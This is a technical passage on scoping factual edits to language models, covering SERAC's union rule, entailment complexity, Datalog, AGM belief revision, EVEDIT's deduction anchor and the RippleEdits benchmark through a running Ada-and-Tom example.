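Ignoring dependence can make an editor's records wrong after later edits. Suppose an editor records that Ada's move from Oslo to Bergen doesn't affect her country, and discards the link between the two. If a later edit makes Bergen part of Denmark, her country becomes Denmark. The earlier record is then wrong, because her country wouldn't have changed if she had stayed in Oslo.

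Whether a query depends on a triple can vary with how $K$ represents the world. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, consider the edit "The president of the US is Joe Biden". They treat "Where does the president of the US live in?" as out of scope because the edit doesn't change the answer, the White House. If $K$ stores the residence as a property of the office, the answer doesn't depend on who is president. If $K$ stores it as a property of the person, the answer does depend on who is president, and it stays the same only if the new president's address is up to date.

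### Why the scopes of several edits don't add up

Mitchell and colleagues extend their definition to several edits by taking the union of the individual scopes, whether the edits arrive one after another or all at once. Two more edits to the world of Ada and Tom show that this rule can include too much and can also include too little. Each corrects the record of who founded a company:

Edit 2: (Larch Labs, founded by, Ada Venn) → (Larch Labs, founded by, Tom Berg)

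Edit 3: (Fir Labs, founded by, Tom Berg) → (Fir Labs, founded by, Ada Venn)

Each company has one founder, and both founders live in Oslo before any edit.

| Edits accepted | City of Larch Labs' founder | City of Fir Labs' founder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oslo | Oslo |
| Edit 1 | Lisbon | Oslo |
| Edit 2 | Oslo | Oslo |
| Edit 3 | Oslo | Oslo |
| Edits 1 and 2 | Oslo | Oslo |
| Edits 1 and 3 | Lisbon | Lisbon |

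The Larch Labs query is in the scope of Edit 1, because Ada founded the company and moved to Lisbon. It is therefore in the union of the scopes of Edits 1 and 2. But when both edits hold, the founder is Tom, who still lives in Oslo. The answer is the same as before, so the query isn't in the joint scope.

The Fir Labs query is outside the scope of Edit 1 because Tom founded that company and hasn't moved. It is also outside the scope of Edit 3 because replacing one Oslo resident with another doesn't change the city. The query is therefore outside the union of the two scopes, but applying both edits changes its answer, since the founder is then Ada, who lives in Lisbon.

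The same thing can happen without any chain from one edited fact to another. Take the query "Does either founder live in Oslo?" If only Ada or only Tom leaves, the answer is still yes because the other founder lives there. If both leave, the answer changes to no. Edits can also cancel each other out. If Ada moves to Lisbon and a later edit moves her back to Oslo, the two edits together change nothing, although the first alone changes her city and country, among other things.

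The union is correct when a query needs just one triple and no two edits concern the same triple, because at most one edit can then affect the answer. Ordinary paraphrases of unrelated edits meet these conditions, which may explain why the rule seems natural.

SERAC, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues propose, has the union rule built into its gate. For each stored edit $z_i$ and query $x$, its scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that $x$ is in scope. The gate selects the edit with the highest score and uses it if that score is at least 0.5. A query passes exactly when at least one edit reaches 0.5, so the set of accepted queries is the union of the sets accepted for each edit alone. Even if the classifier were perfect for each edit alone, with Edits 1 and 2 in the store it would match the Larch Labs query to Edit 1 and lead to the answer "Lisbon". With Edits 1 and 3, it would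 send the Fir Labs query to the unedited model. Mitchell and colleagues limit retrieval to one edit because this reduces interference between edits, which helps when the edits are unrelated.

Chen and colleagues reject the union rule because several edits together may imply input-output pairs that no single edit implies. They define the scope of an edit as the set of pairs it implies, so the scope of a set of edits is everything the edits imply together. Their editor, EREN, can use several stored edits for one query.

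This corrects the Fir Labs case but not necessarily the Larch Labs case. If "imply" means entail and the background stays fixed, then monotonicity guarantees that Edits 1 and 2 together imply everything that Edit 1 implies. The joint scope could be larger than the union but never smaller. It shrinks in the Larch Labs case because Edit 2 removes a background fact, that Ada founded the company, on which a consequence of Edit 1 relied. A definition that covers both cases has to apply all the edits to the background first. For a set of edits $E$, with $K_E$ for the facts after all of them,

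$$\mathrm{scope}(E \mid K) = \{q : \mathrm{ans}(q, K) \neq \mathrm{ans}(q, K_E)\}.$$

Under this definition, whether a stored edit matters to a query can change every time another edit arrives.

### What it costs to decide entailment

To apply the definition, we work out a query's answers twice, once from $K$ and once from $K_E$. The difficulty depends on the language used to write the facts and rules.

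First-order logic can express rules with "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", which covers most of what people want to say about relations. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of premises and every conclusion in this language, whether the premises entail the conclusion. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but if none exists, the search may go on forever.

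This is tolerable when a question has exactly one answer under each set of facts, because a gate can search both sets in parallel and compare the answers once it has found both. But if Ada's home is unknown before the edit, the search through $K$ may never end, and the gate can't determine whether no answer exists or the search needs more time. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that considering only finite worlds doesn't solve the problem if those worlds can be of any size.

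Fixing the list of people, places and companies in advance does solve it. We can then replace each general rule with a separate copy for every combination of names, which leaves only whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". This is propositional logic, where entailment is decidable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* explains, a formula is valid exactly when its negation can't be true. So we can test whether $K$ entails a statement by checking whether $K$ and the statement's negation can both be true.

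The obvious check for entailment tries every way of making the statements true or false, which is $2^n$ combinations for $n$ statements. Sixty statements have more combinations than the universe's age in seconds, a comparison adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Better algorithms handle many large cases, but none is known to be fast on all of them. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that deciding whether a propositional formula can be true is NP-complete, so deciding entailment is coNP-complete. One combination that makes the premises true and the conclusion false is enough to show that an entailment fails, but a method that always decided entailment in polynomial time would refute the conjecture that P and NP are different.

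The closure also usually can't be written down. Falakh and colleagues note that deductively closed sets contain infinitely many statements in all but extremely simple cases. For example, Edit 1 entails that Ada lives in Lisbon or Tom lives in Madrid, that she lives in Lisbon or Tom lives in Rome, and so on. A practical editor has to store a finite set of facts and derive only the consequences that someone could ask about.

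### Fact triples and Datalog

Fact triples with simple rules about relations belong to a much cheaper language called Datalog. A Datalog rule derives one fact from one or more others, with no "or", no "not" and no functions that create new objects. Three rules cover the country, founder and alias queries, where the part to the left of each arrow follows from the part to its right:

$$\begin{aligned}
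\text{LivesInCountry}(x, z) &\leftarrow \text{LivesIn}(x, y),\ \text{InCountry}(y, z)\\
\text{FounderCity}(c, y) &\leftarrow \text{FoundedBy}(c, x),\ \text{LivesIn}(x, y)\\
\text{LivesIn}(x, y) &\leftarrow \text{PenNameOf}(x, w),\ \text{LivesIn}(w, y)
\end{aligned}$$

Symmetry and transitivity fit the same format. If Ada is Tom's sibling, then Tom is Ada's sibling. If a district is in a city and the city is in a country, then the district is in the country.

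Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, describes a basic algorithm that applies every rule to the known facts and repeats until a round adds nothing new. After Edit 1, the first round derives that Ada lives in Portugal, Tom in Norway, Larch Labs' founder in Lisbon, Fir Labs' founder in Oslo, and Mira Holt in Lisbon. The second round uses the new fact about Mira Holt to derive that she lives in Portugal. The third adds nothing, so the algorithm stops.

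Running the same rules on the original facts gives Oslo and Norway wherever Ada is involved. Not counting reversed questions such as "Who lives in Lisbon?", the edit changes five answers: Ada's city and country, Mira Holt's city and country, and the city of Larch Labs' founder. Tom's country and the city of Fir Labs' founder do not change.

Krötzsch bounds the computation time by counting the copies of each rule produced by filling in names for its variables. With $N$ names, a rule with $m$ variables has $N^m$ copies. Each rule above has three variables, so 1,000 names give a billion copies per rule, but this number grows only as the cube of the number of names. Once the copies exist, finding everything that follows takes time proportional to their total size. The closure also stays finite, since $N$ names and $R$ two-place relations allow at most $RN^2$ different facts.

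For a fixed set of rules, the running time is therefore polynomial in the number of facts. *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, a survey by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, reports that the problem is complete for exponential time when the rules vary too, because a longer rule can have more variables and the number of variables is the exponent in $N^m$. The polynomial bound is the relevant one for most editors, since facts such as where a person lives change while rules such as the one linking cities to countries stay the same. An editor that accepted arbitrary new rules as edits would lose the polynomial bound.

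Allowing functions removes the guarantee. With a function "mother of", a program can refer to Ada's mother, her mother's mother and so on without end. Dantsin and colleagues show that rules with functions can express addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and that entailment is then undecidable. A question such as how old Ada was when she moved needs arithmetic, so an editor would have to do this arithmetic outside the rules or limit it to a fixed range of numbers.

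### What the rules can't express

Datalog has no "not", so it can't derive that Ada doesn't live in Oslo. A common convention treats every underivable fact as false, which gives the right answer after Edit 1. Dantsin and colleagues note that this convention differs from ordinary logical consequence. The convention also makes "Ada was born in Bergen" false because nobody has recorded her birthplace.

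Rules with exceptions are harder to handle. Suppose there is a rule that people work in the city where they live, but Ada commutes to Oslo. After Edit 1, the rule implies that she works in Lisbon, and storing the fact that she works in Oslo doesn't remove that conclusion. Krötzsch notes that entailments in Datalog always remain true when more facts are added, so an edit that only adds a fact can never withdraw an answer. An extension called semipositive Datalog lets a rule require that a stored fact be absent. The rule could then apply only to people who aren't on a list of commuters, though someone would have to maintain that list. Semipositive Datalog still runs in polynomial time for fixed rules.

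Monotonicity also prevents plain Datalog from counting, or even from determining whether a database has an odd or even number of entries. It therefore can't derive that Edit 1 changes the answer to "How many founders live in Oslo?" from two to one.

The rules also have no degrees of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates deductive arguments, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises only make it more likely. "Footballers live in the country of their club" is a good inductive guess, but a Datalog program has to treat it as certain or leave it out. Errors accumulate when one conclusion feeds into the next. If three rules are each right 90% of the time, independently, all three are right together only about 73% of the time.

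Vague words cause a different problem. The answer to "Does Ada live near Tom?" surely changes when she moves to Lisbon, but there is no exact distance at which "near" stops applying. A rule that treats nearness as transitive would link Oslo to Lisbon through a chain of neighboring towns. A cut-off of 50 kilometers avoids that, but it gives different answers for two homes a few meters apart on either side of the limit.

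Liu and colleagues use a language model instead of written rules to define the closure. A statement belongs to the closure if the model, given the facts $K$ in its prompt, assigns the corresponding answer a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon$ below 0.5. This model can be more capable than the one being edited, and it can draw on word meanings and typical cases that nobody has written down as rules.

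But a closure defined this way need not be monotone. In one test, Liu and colleagues asked models which country a city was in, with and without a false statement that it was near a city in another country. The statement made the models less certain of their answers, and the drop appeared to be larger in models with stronger reasoning abilities. A large enough drop removes a fact from the closure. An exception requires this, but it could equally happen to a fact that the edit should have left alone.

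## Which existing facts are held fixed

Swapping a single triple, as in Edit 1, is enough only if the other background facts are compatible with the new one, and often they aren't. Suppose the background contains four statements about Ada's work:

- Ada works for Larch Labs.
- Larch Labs has its office in Oslo.
- Ada works at her employer's office.
- Anyone who works at an office lives in the city where the office is.

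Together, these entail that Ada lives in Oslo. Swapping the triple doesn't remove that conclusion, so after Edit 1 she lives in both Oslo and Lisbon, which breaks the rule that a person has one home city. The editor has to drop at least one of the four statements. Each one dropped gives a different account of the move. The table shows what follows from the remaining three, assuming that every office is in exactly one city.

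| Statement dropped | Story | Who employs Ada? | Where is Larch Labs' office? | In which city does Ada work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before Edit 1) | | Larch Labs | Oslo | Oslo |
| She works for Larch Labs | She changed jobs | Another employer | Oslo | Lisbon |
| The office is in Oslo | The office moved | Larch Labs | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| She works at the office | She works remotely | Larch Labs | Oslo | Unknown |
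| Office workers live in the office's city | She commutes | Larch Labs | Oslo | Oslo |

The first and last queries are in scope if Ada changed jobs, but none of the three is if she commutes. The four statements are inconsistent, so at least one must be dropped, but logic doesn't determine which.

### Belief revision and the choice of what to drop

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this choice since the 1980s as belief revision. The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents beliefs as a logically closed set of sentences $K$ and defines three operations on it. Expansion, $K + p$, adds the sentence $p$ and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and enough other sentences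 that $p$ no longer follows. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

Expansion is the wrong operation for Edit 1. The old facts entail that Ada doesn't live in Lisbon, so adding that she does produces a contradiction. A contradiction entails every statement, because there is no possible world in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Every city would then be an answer to "In which city does Tom live?"

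Revision avoids this by contracting before it expands, a rule known as the Levi identity:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

Here $p$ is "Ada lives in Lisbon", so the contraction must remove "Ada doesn't live in Lisbon". That sentence follows from her living in Oslo and having only one home city. An editor could drop the one-city rule and let her live in both places, but Edit 1 is a request to replace Oslo, so the rule should stay. The contraction therefore has to remove "Ada lives in Oslo" and at least one of the four statements that entail it.

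In AGM, the options are called remainders, the largest subsets of the beliefs that don't entail the unwanted sentence. The four statements have four remainders, each missing one statement, which match the four stories in the table. A selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the contraction keeps only what they have in common. Picking a single remainder gives one row of the table. Picking all four leaves none of the statements, because each is missing from one remainder. If the function picks the remainders for changing jobs and working remotely, the contraction keeps the office's location and the rule about office workers, and the answer to "Who employs Ada?" becomes "unknown".

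AGM itself applies this procedure to closed sets, which have many more remainders. Working from a short list of explicit sentences follows a later variant called belief bases. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) describes this variant as closer to how language expresses beliefs.

The selection function needs a ranking of which beliefs to keep. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by "epistemic entrenchment", roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and dropping the least entrenched first. Natural laws should generally outrank single facts because they explain more. If an editor treated every general statement this way, it would keep the rule about office workers and exclude the possibility that Ada commutes. That seems backwards, since the rule is only a rule of thumb and probably the least certain of the four statements. AGM allows either ranking. Almeida and Casals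 (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory requires such preferences but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

Preferring the smallest change doesn't determine which facts to keep either, because there is more than one way to measure a change. Falakh and colleagues list the principles of revision in order of priority: accept the new information, stay consistent, and otherwise preserve old beliefs. Each story about Ada drops exactly one statement, so they tie if we count dropped statements. Counting changed answers instead favors commuting, which changes none of the answers in the table. If forty colleagues also work at the office, moving it to Lisbon moves all their homes too, although it still drops only one statement. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, also show that a learner who always makes the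 smallest change succeeds in a wide range of situations but can't learn everything that less conservative learners can.

AGM also doesn't represent the reasons behind a belief, as *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* points out. Suppose a directory lists Ada's home as Frogner, a district of Oslo. The editor learns that the directory is unreliable and withdraws the belief that she lives in Oslo, and with it the belief that she lives in Frogner. A reliable source then confirms that she lives in Oslo. Under AGM's recovery postulate, adding a belief back restores everything lost when it was removed, so the editor would again believe that she lives in Frogner, even though the only evidence for this was the unreliable directory. This happens because the contracted set still contains "if Ada lives in Oslo, she lives in Frogner". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives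 similar counterexamples and calls recovery the most debated postulate in the field. In a memory-based editor, deleting a stored edit restores the earlier state, which is right if the edit was a mistake, but a new edit that repeats an old fact should not automatically restore everything that was lost with that fact.

### Correcting a record and recording a change

Edit 1 could mean that Ada moved or that the record was always wrong. New information counts as a correction in AGM revision, and as news that the world has changed in a separate theory called belief update. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) draws this distinction and credits the standard version of update to Katsuno and Mendelzon. In an example from Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, a database lists Table 7 in Office 1, and new information places it in Office 2. Under update,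 one can conclude that somebody moved the table, whereas under revision one concludes that the old entry was false.

The difference affects which queries are in scope. Suppose someone asks where Ada lived last year. If Edit 1 corrects a long-standing error, the answer changes from Oslo to Lisbon, so the query is in scope. If it records a recent move, the answer is still Oslo, so the query is out of scope.

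Revision and update can also give different answers to questions about the present. Suppose instead that the record contains only the fact that exactly one of Ada and Tom lives in Lisbon. A message then arrives that Ada lives there. Revision adds this to the record, since nothing contradicts it, and it follows that Tom doesn't live there. Update considers each world the record allows separately. If Ada already lived in Lisbon, nothing changes, and if Tom did, both now live there. The answer to "Does Tom live in Lisbon?" therefore changes from "unknown" to "no" under revision, but stays "unknown" under update.

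Friedman and Halpern argue that much of this difference comes from the language used to describe the world. "Ada lives in Oslo" can stop being true because it refers implicitly to the present. Adding a date, as in "Ada lived in Oslo in March 2025", prevents this. If every proposition has a date, update comes very close to satisfying AGM's requirements for revision. An editor could therefore store dates with its triples, so that a move to Lisbon leaves earlier addresses intact, but the dates would still not show which of the four statements about her work has stopped being true.

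They also note that both theories assume an observation carries no information beyond its content. Someone trekking in Nepal who sees that it is raining in Boston may also learn that cable television is available in Nepal. Similarly, if Larch Labs' staff newsletter reported Ada's move, she probably still works there, but a fact triple doesn't record where the news appeared.

### EVEDIT and the deduction anchor

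Liu and colleagues use the deduction anchor to decide which old facts an edit removes. With $A$ for the anchor and $E$ for the edit, the editing boundary is $\mathrm{Cn}(A \cup E)$. The facts to delete, $D$, are those whose negations lie inside the boundary, and the edited set $K'$ is the closure of what remains together with the edit:

$$D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in \mathrm{Cn}(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = \mathrm{Cn}\big((K \setminus D) \cup E\big).$$

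Suppose Edit 1 states that Ada lives in Lisbon and not Oslo. If the anchor contains three of the statements about her work but not "Ada works for Larch Labs", the boundary entails that she doesn't work there. The formula deletes that statement and keeps the other three. Anchoring a different three statements gives a different row of the table.

Leaving the anchor unstated means using a default, and the paper argues that both obvious defaults fail. One is an empty anchor. With an empty anchor, the formula keeps all four statements, because the edit contradicts "Ada lives in Oslo" but none of the four individually. Together they again entail that she lives in Oslo, and the resulting contradiction makes every statement true, which Liu and colleagues call knowledge explosion.

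The other default, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Cohen and colleagues, anchors everything that the edit alone doesn't contradict. The anchor then contains all four statements, which together contradict the edit. Liu and colleagues conclude that this also causes an explosion. But taken literally, their formula deletes every old fact, because a contradictory boundary contains the negation of each one, and keeps only what follows from the edit alone. Either outcome ruins the answer about Tom's home, which is unrelated to the edit.

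The paper also proves that a workable anchor exists for edits of this kind. The proof uses a procedure that goes through a list of the old facts and accepts each one that is compatible with the edit and the facts already accepted. If the list contains only the four statements, in the order given above, the procedure accepts the first three and rejects the rule about office workers, so Ada commutes. If the order is reversed, it rejects the statement about her job at Larch Labs. The order of the list determines which facts are kept, as AGM's ranking does, and the proof holds for any order.

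The paper addresses this by replacing the bare triple with a description of the event behind it. "Larch Labs moved its office to Lisbon in May, and Ada moved with it" determines the answers to all three queries in the table and makes clear that the world changed. One edit in the benchmark changes a musician's instrument from violin to piano. In its event description, she was a professional violinist until 2023 and discovered the piano in 2024, so the violin remains the correct answer for the earlier years.

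To build the benchmark, Liu and colleagues started with the 21,918 edits in CounterFact. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to remove about 7,000 that couldn't happen as future events and to write descriptions for the remaining 15,157. For each of 500 randomly chosen events, they also used it to write five questions, including one the description doesn't answer, such as how many hours a day the musician practices. The correct response to that one is "I don't know".

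Unedited models were more certain of their answers when their prompt contained the event description than when it contained only the bare fact. This also held when the questions came from the triples, which should have favored the bare facts. The test measured certainty, so it doesn't show that the answers were correct.

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and automatically scored how consistent the answers were with the event. For ROME and GRACE, GPT-3.5-turbo first split each event into triples. The paper's method, Self-Edit, has the model write questions about the event and answer them with the description in context. It then fine-tunes the model to recite the event before answering. The table gives scores on questions that the events do answer.

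| Method | 1 event | 10 events | 59 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.336 | Not tested |
| GRACE, radius 25 | 0.441 | 0.443 | Not tested |
| Events in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.662 | 0.495 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.523 |

The row for events in the prompt is the most relevant to memory-based editors, which can also add stored text to the prompt. The model answered much better with a single event than with all 59 together. This suggests that a gate that finds the right event would help considerably, though the experiment didn't include one.

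Self-Edit was poor at recognizing where an event's consequences end. It answered "I don't know" to 32% of the unanswerable questions, and only about 30% of its "I don't know" answers were correct. One question in five was unanswerable, so answering "I don't know" at random would have been correct 20% of the time.

Event descriptions also help only if they contain the relevant details, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. "Ada moved to Lisbon in May" describes an event, but it is consistent with all four stories about her work. A language model invented the benchmark's events, so the results show what a model can do when given context, which real edits may not include.

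### Degrees of belief

An editor can assign probabilities to several stories when it has no way to determine which is true. Hase and colleagues take as their standard a Bayesian agent, which updates such probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose that after Edit 1 this agent assigns 50% to remote work, 30% to a new job, and 10% each to the office having moved and to commuting. It then gives a 70% probability that Ada still works for Larch Labs, 90% that its office is still in Oslo, and 10% that she works in Oslo. All three probabilities have changed, but the most likely answer has changed only for the last query. A gate that either fires or doesn't therefore needs a rule for how large a change in probability must be to trigger it.

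The probabilities also depend on what the agent believed beforehand. If a model already believed that everyone at Larch Labs works remotely, it can reasonably keep Ada's employer unchanged. According to Hase and colleagues, no earlier work on model editing had considered a model's background beliefs when judging its answers after an edit.

Getting the right probabilities from people is also difficult. Hase and colleagues imagine an edit stating that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, and ask how likely it then is to be venomous. Answering takes expertise, and experts may reasonably disagree. If half of them say 10% and half say 90%, none of them holds the average view of 50%. For extreme edits, such as one stating that the moon is made of cheese, people would struggle even to start listing the consequences.

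To solve this, they built an artificial world in which the correct probabilities are known. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and specified by hand which relations depend on which. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied, and their citizenship depends on where they were born. From this they generated 204 million tokens of text and trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on it from scratch. The model memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

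A separate Bayesian model, fitted to the same text, supplies the correct answers. For a person $s$, the probability of an occupation $o$ is

$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_{u} p(o \mid u)\; p(u \mid s),$$

where $u$ ranges over the places where $s$ might have studied. The model estimates $p(u \mid s)$ by counting the sentences that say $s$ studied at $u$. An edit counts as many new sentences of this kind, up to 1,000, so it shifts weight to the new school and to the occupations common among its students. In one case, changing where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

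Hase and colleagues made the edits by fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and tested 5,000 cases. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 96% to 100%, and accuracy on other subjects barely changed. When an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, accuracy on that question fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it, because the edited model almost never changed its answer.

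They tested only one editing method, and they caution that a larger model might do better. The testbed also fixes the direction of influence. Editing where someone studied changes their expected occupation, but editing their occupation doesn't change the estimate of where they studied, because that estimate comes only from sentences about their education. For Ada, whether Edit 1 affects the query about her workplace would depend on the same choice of direction.

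### Stipulating the background

Benchmark builders can reply that they are free to stipulate the background facts, for example that people who move keep their jobs and that companies don't relocate. Cohen and colleagues do something similar with hand-written rules about relations. Liu and colleagues mention curating anchors by hand as an alternative they didn't explore.

Stipulating which facts stay fixed settles how to score a query, because the same answer should then follow for every editor tested. This can take more detail than expected. The two stipulations above leave open where Ada works, because she may work remotely or commute, so the benchmark needs a third. The stipulated facts must also be compatible with the edit. If they include all four statements about her work, there is no consistent answer to score.

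Another option is to test only queries that have the same answer under every plausible story. Ada lives in Portugal in all four stories, and Tom still lives in Oslo unless the office moved and he works there. This requires fewer arbitrary decisions, but it excludes the workplace query and others like it.

Neither approach determines what an editor should do in deployment, where it may receive only a triple, with no background. A gate trained on a benchmark in which people always keep their jobs can learn never to activate on questions about employers. It would score perfectly on those questions but fail for anyone who moved to take a new job.

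The facts stored in the model can also differ from the stipulated facts. If the benchmark places Larch Labs' office in Oslo but the model places it in Bergen, the model can reason correctly from the edit and still be marked wrong. Putting the stipulated facts in the prompt removes this mismatch, but the model must then change its conclusions when those facts change.

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave small language models some premises and a question, changed one premise, and asked the question again. On 30 tests, Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% correctly before the change and 47% after it. When its first answer was right but the change made a different answer correct, it kept the old answer 60% of the time. On a set of 20 tests, Phi-4-mini answered 95% correctly before the change and 85% after it. The samples are small and the largest models had only about four billion parameters, so the percentages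 are weak evidence about current frontier models.

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the change added a premise supporting the statement in question, and wrong every time it removed the support for an earlier answer or added a fact that defeated that answer. An editor could easily remove support in this way by deleting the statement that Ada works for Larch Labs when no other employer is on record. The answer should then become "unknown", but a model with this weakness would keep answering "Larch Labs".

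## Aliases, compositions and relation rules in ripple-effect benchmarks

A benchmark needs a finite list of test queries, but the closure is usually infinite and depends on the choice of background facts. RippleEdits (Cohen et al., 2023) takes its background facts from Wikidata and tests a few kinds of consequence that a program can generate from it.

Cohen and colleagues represent a model's knowledge as a set $\mathcal{K}$ of fact triples. For an edit $\delta: (e, r, o) \to (e, r, o^*)$, the ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of further triples that the model must add, change or delete so that $\mathcal{K}$ matches the world after the edit. This is roughly the changed-answers definition of scope, restricted to facts that fit in a triple.

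The number of triples in $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the edit's severity. Edit 1 has a severity of four because it changed four answers in the Datalog example besides Ada's own city. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be far more severe, since it would also change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and many other facts. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to popular entities to be generally more severe, because more facts involve those entities. The average popular subject in the benchmark has 115 Wikidata facts, compared with 13 for a random one.

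The full ripple effect of an edit can be too large to test, so the benchmark covers only facts within two hops of the edit's subject or object, where each hop follows one triple. It also covers only 54 relations, because Cohen and colleagues wrote the rules and question templates by hand. For each relation $r$, they listed a set $D_r$ of relations that depend on it. If the object of $r$ changes for some subject, the objects of the relations in $D_r$ should change for that subject too. The set for "mother" includes "sibling", "aunt" and "uncle". Each relation in $D_r$ has a rule for deriving its new object.

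### The six criteria

Four of the benchmark's criteria cover facts that should change with the edit, and two cover facts that should stay the same. Edit 1 can illustrate most of them, but two are easier to show with a relation that takes several objects. Suppose Ada has a sister, Nora Venn, and a DNA test reveals that Tom is Ada's brother:

Edit 4: (Ada Venn, sibling, {Nora Venn}) → (Ada Venn, sibling, {Nora Venn, Tom Berg})

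Subject aliasing tests whether the edit reaches queries that use another name for its subject. For every alias $e'$ of $e$, the expected change is

$$(e', r, o) \to (e', r, o^*).$$

The answer to "In which city does Mira Holt live?" therefore changes from Oslo to Lisbon. A gate needs an alias table to connect this query with Edit 1.

Composition through the object goes from the edited fact to a fact about its object. If $(o, r', z)$ and $(o^*, r', z^*)$ are both facts, the expected change is

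$$(e, r \circ r', z) \to (e, r \circ r', z^*),$$

where $r \circ r'$ means following $r$ and then $r'$. With "lives in" as $r$ and "in country" as $r'$, the country where Ada lives changes from Norway to Portugal. A gate can find Ada's name in this query, but it also needs facts about the new object, in this case that Lisbon is in Portugal.

Composition through the subject reaches the edited fact by way of another entity. If $(e', r', e)$ is a fact, the expected change is

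$$(e', r' \circ r, o) \to (e', r' \circ r, o^*).$$

Ada founded Larch Labs, so the city where its founder lives changes from Oslo to Lisbon. To detect this, a gate needs the facts that have Ada as their object.

Logical generalization covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule about relations. For example, "sibling" is symmetric and "location" is transitive:

$$(e, \text{sibling}, o) \Leftrightarrow (o, \text{sibling}, e)$$

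$$(e, \text{location}, o) \land (o, \text{location}, z) \Rightarrow (e, \text{location}, z)$$

The sibling relation is symmetric, so Edit 4 also makes Ada a sibling of Tom, and the answer to "Who is Tom Berg's sibling?" is now Ada. The edit contains no triple with Tom as its subject, so a gate needs the symmetry rule to recognize that the question is in scope. In general, the rule for a relation $r'$ in $D_r$ produces a test fact $(x, r', z')$, where $x$ is the edit's subject, its old object or its new object.

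The remaining two criteria test what should stay the same. Preservation applies when a relation takes several objects, and requires that

$$(e, r, o') \text{ remains for every earlier object } o' \neq o^*.$$

Nora, for instance, is still Ada's sister after Edit 4. Relation specificity requires that

$$(e, r', z) \text{ remains for every relation } r' \neq r \text{ outside } D_r,$$

so Edit 1 should not affect Ada's birthplace.

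| Criterion | Query | Names in the query | Correct answer after the edit | What a gate needs besides the edit and the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | "In which city does Mira Holt live?" | An alias of the subject | Lisbon | An alias table |
| Composition through the object | "In which country does Ada live?" | The subject | Portugal | Facts about the new object, and about the old one to tell whether the answer changes |
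| Composition through the subject | "In which city does the founder of Larch Labs live?" | Neither the subject nor an object | Lisbon | Facts that point to the subject |
| Logical generalization | "Who is Tom Berg's sibling?" | The new object | Ada | A rule about the relation |
| Preservation | "Who is a sibling of Ada other than Tom?" | The subject and the new object | Nora, as before | That the relation takes several objects |
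| Relation specificity | "Where was Ada born?" | The subject | No change | That birthplace doesn't depend on residence |

Composition through the subject is the hardest to detect, because the query may not contain any name from the edit. A system has to establish that the founder of Larch Labs is Ada. It can look up the founder when the query arrives, or list everything that refers to Ada when it stores the edit.

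Once the gate has selected the edit, however, the founder and alias queries are easy to answer, because the answer to both is the edit's own object. An editor like INLAY, which can only repeat that object, could answer both. But its low scores on composition through the object and logical generalization could come from the answer step rather than the gate.

Gates that rely on closeness can wrongly treat the preservation queries as in scope. Cohen and colleagues phrase these queries with templates such as "The award received by X which is not Y is", where Y is the new object. Each query therefore contains the edit's subject, relation and new object, but the edit shouldn't change its answer.

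The criterion that covers a question can also depend on how a database stores the facts. If the database records only cities and their countries, the question of which country Ada lives in is a composition. If it has a separate relation "country of residence" that depends on "lives in", the same question falls under logical generalization. A gate that receives only the question can't distinguish these cases.

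### From Wikidata to test queries

The edits are divided into three subsets. RECENT has 2,000 facts that Wikidata's editors had modified within 250 days after July 2022. Models of the time had probably not learned these facts. RANDOM and POPULAR each have 1,000 false edits, which a program made by replacing the object of a true fact with another of the same type, for example making London the capital of France. Each subject in POPULAR had one of the 1,000 most viewed Wikipedia pages in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. The paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000.

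The program then generates the test queries from the database. For composition through the object, it collects the triples whose subject is the new object. For composition through the subject, it collects the triples whose object is the edited subject. It takes aliases from Wikidata's lists. The average POPULAR edit has 7.8 queries for relation specificity, 6.1 for composition through the object, 4.7 for aliasing, 3.9 for composition through the subject, 2.6 for logical generalization and 0.5 for preservation.

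The procedure does not compare the new answer with the old one. If Ada moved from Oslo to Bergen, the procedure would still generate the query about her country, with "Norway" as the expected answer. This query is out of scope under the 2022 definition, so a gate that never fires would pass this test of composition.

Cohen and colleagues checked 200 random queries by hand. In all of them, the subject and object were of the right type for the relation, and 98.5% were grammatical. But this check doesn't establish that the expected answer follows from the edit.

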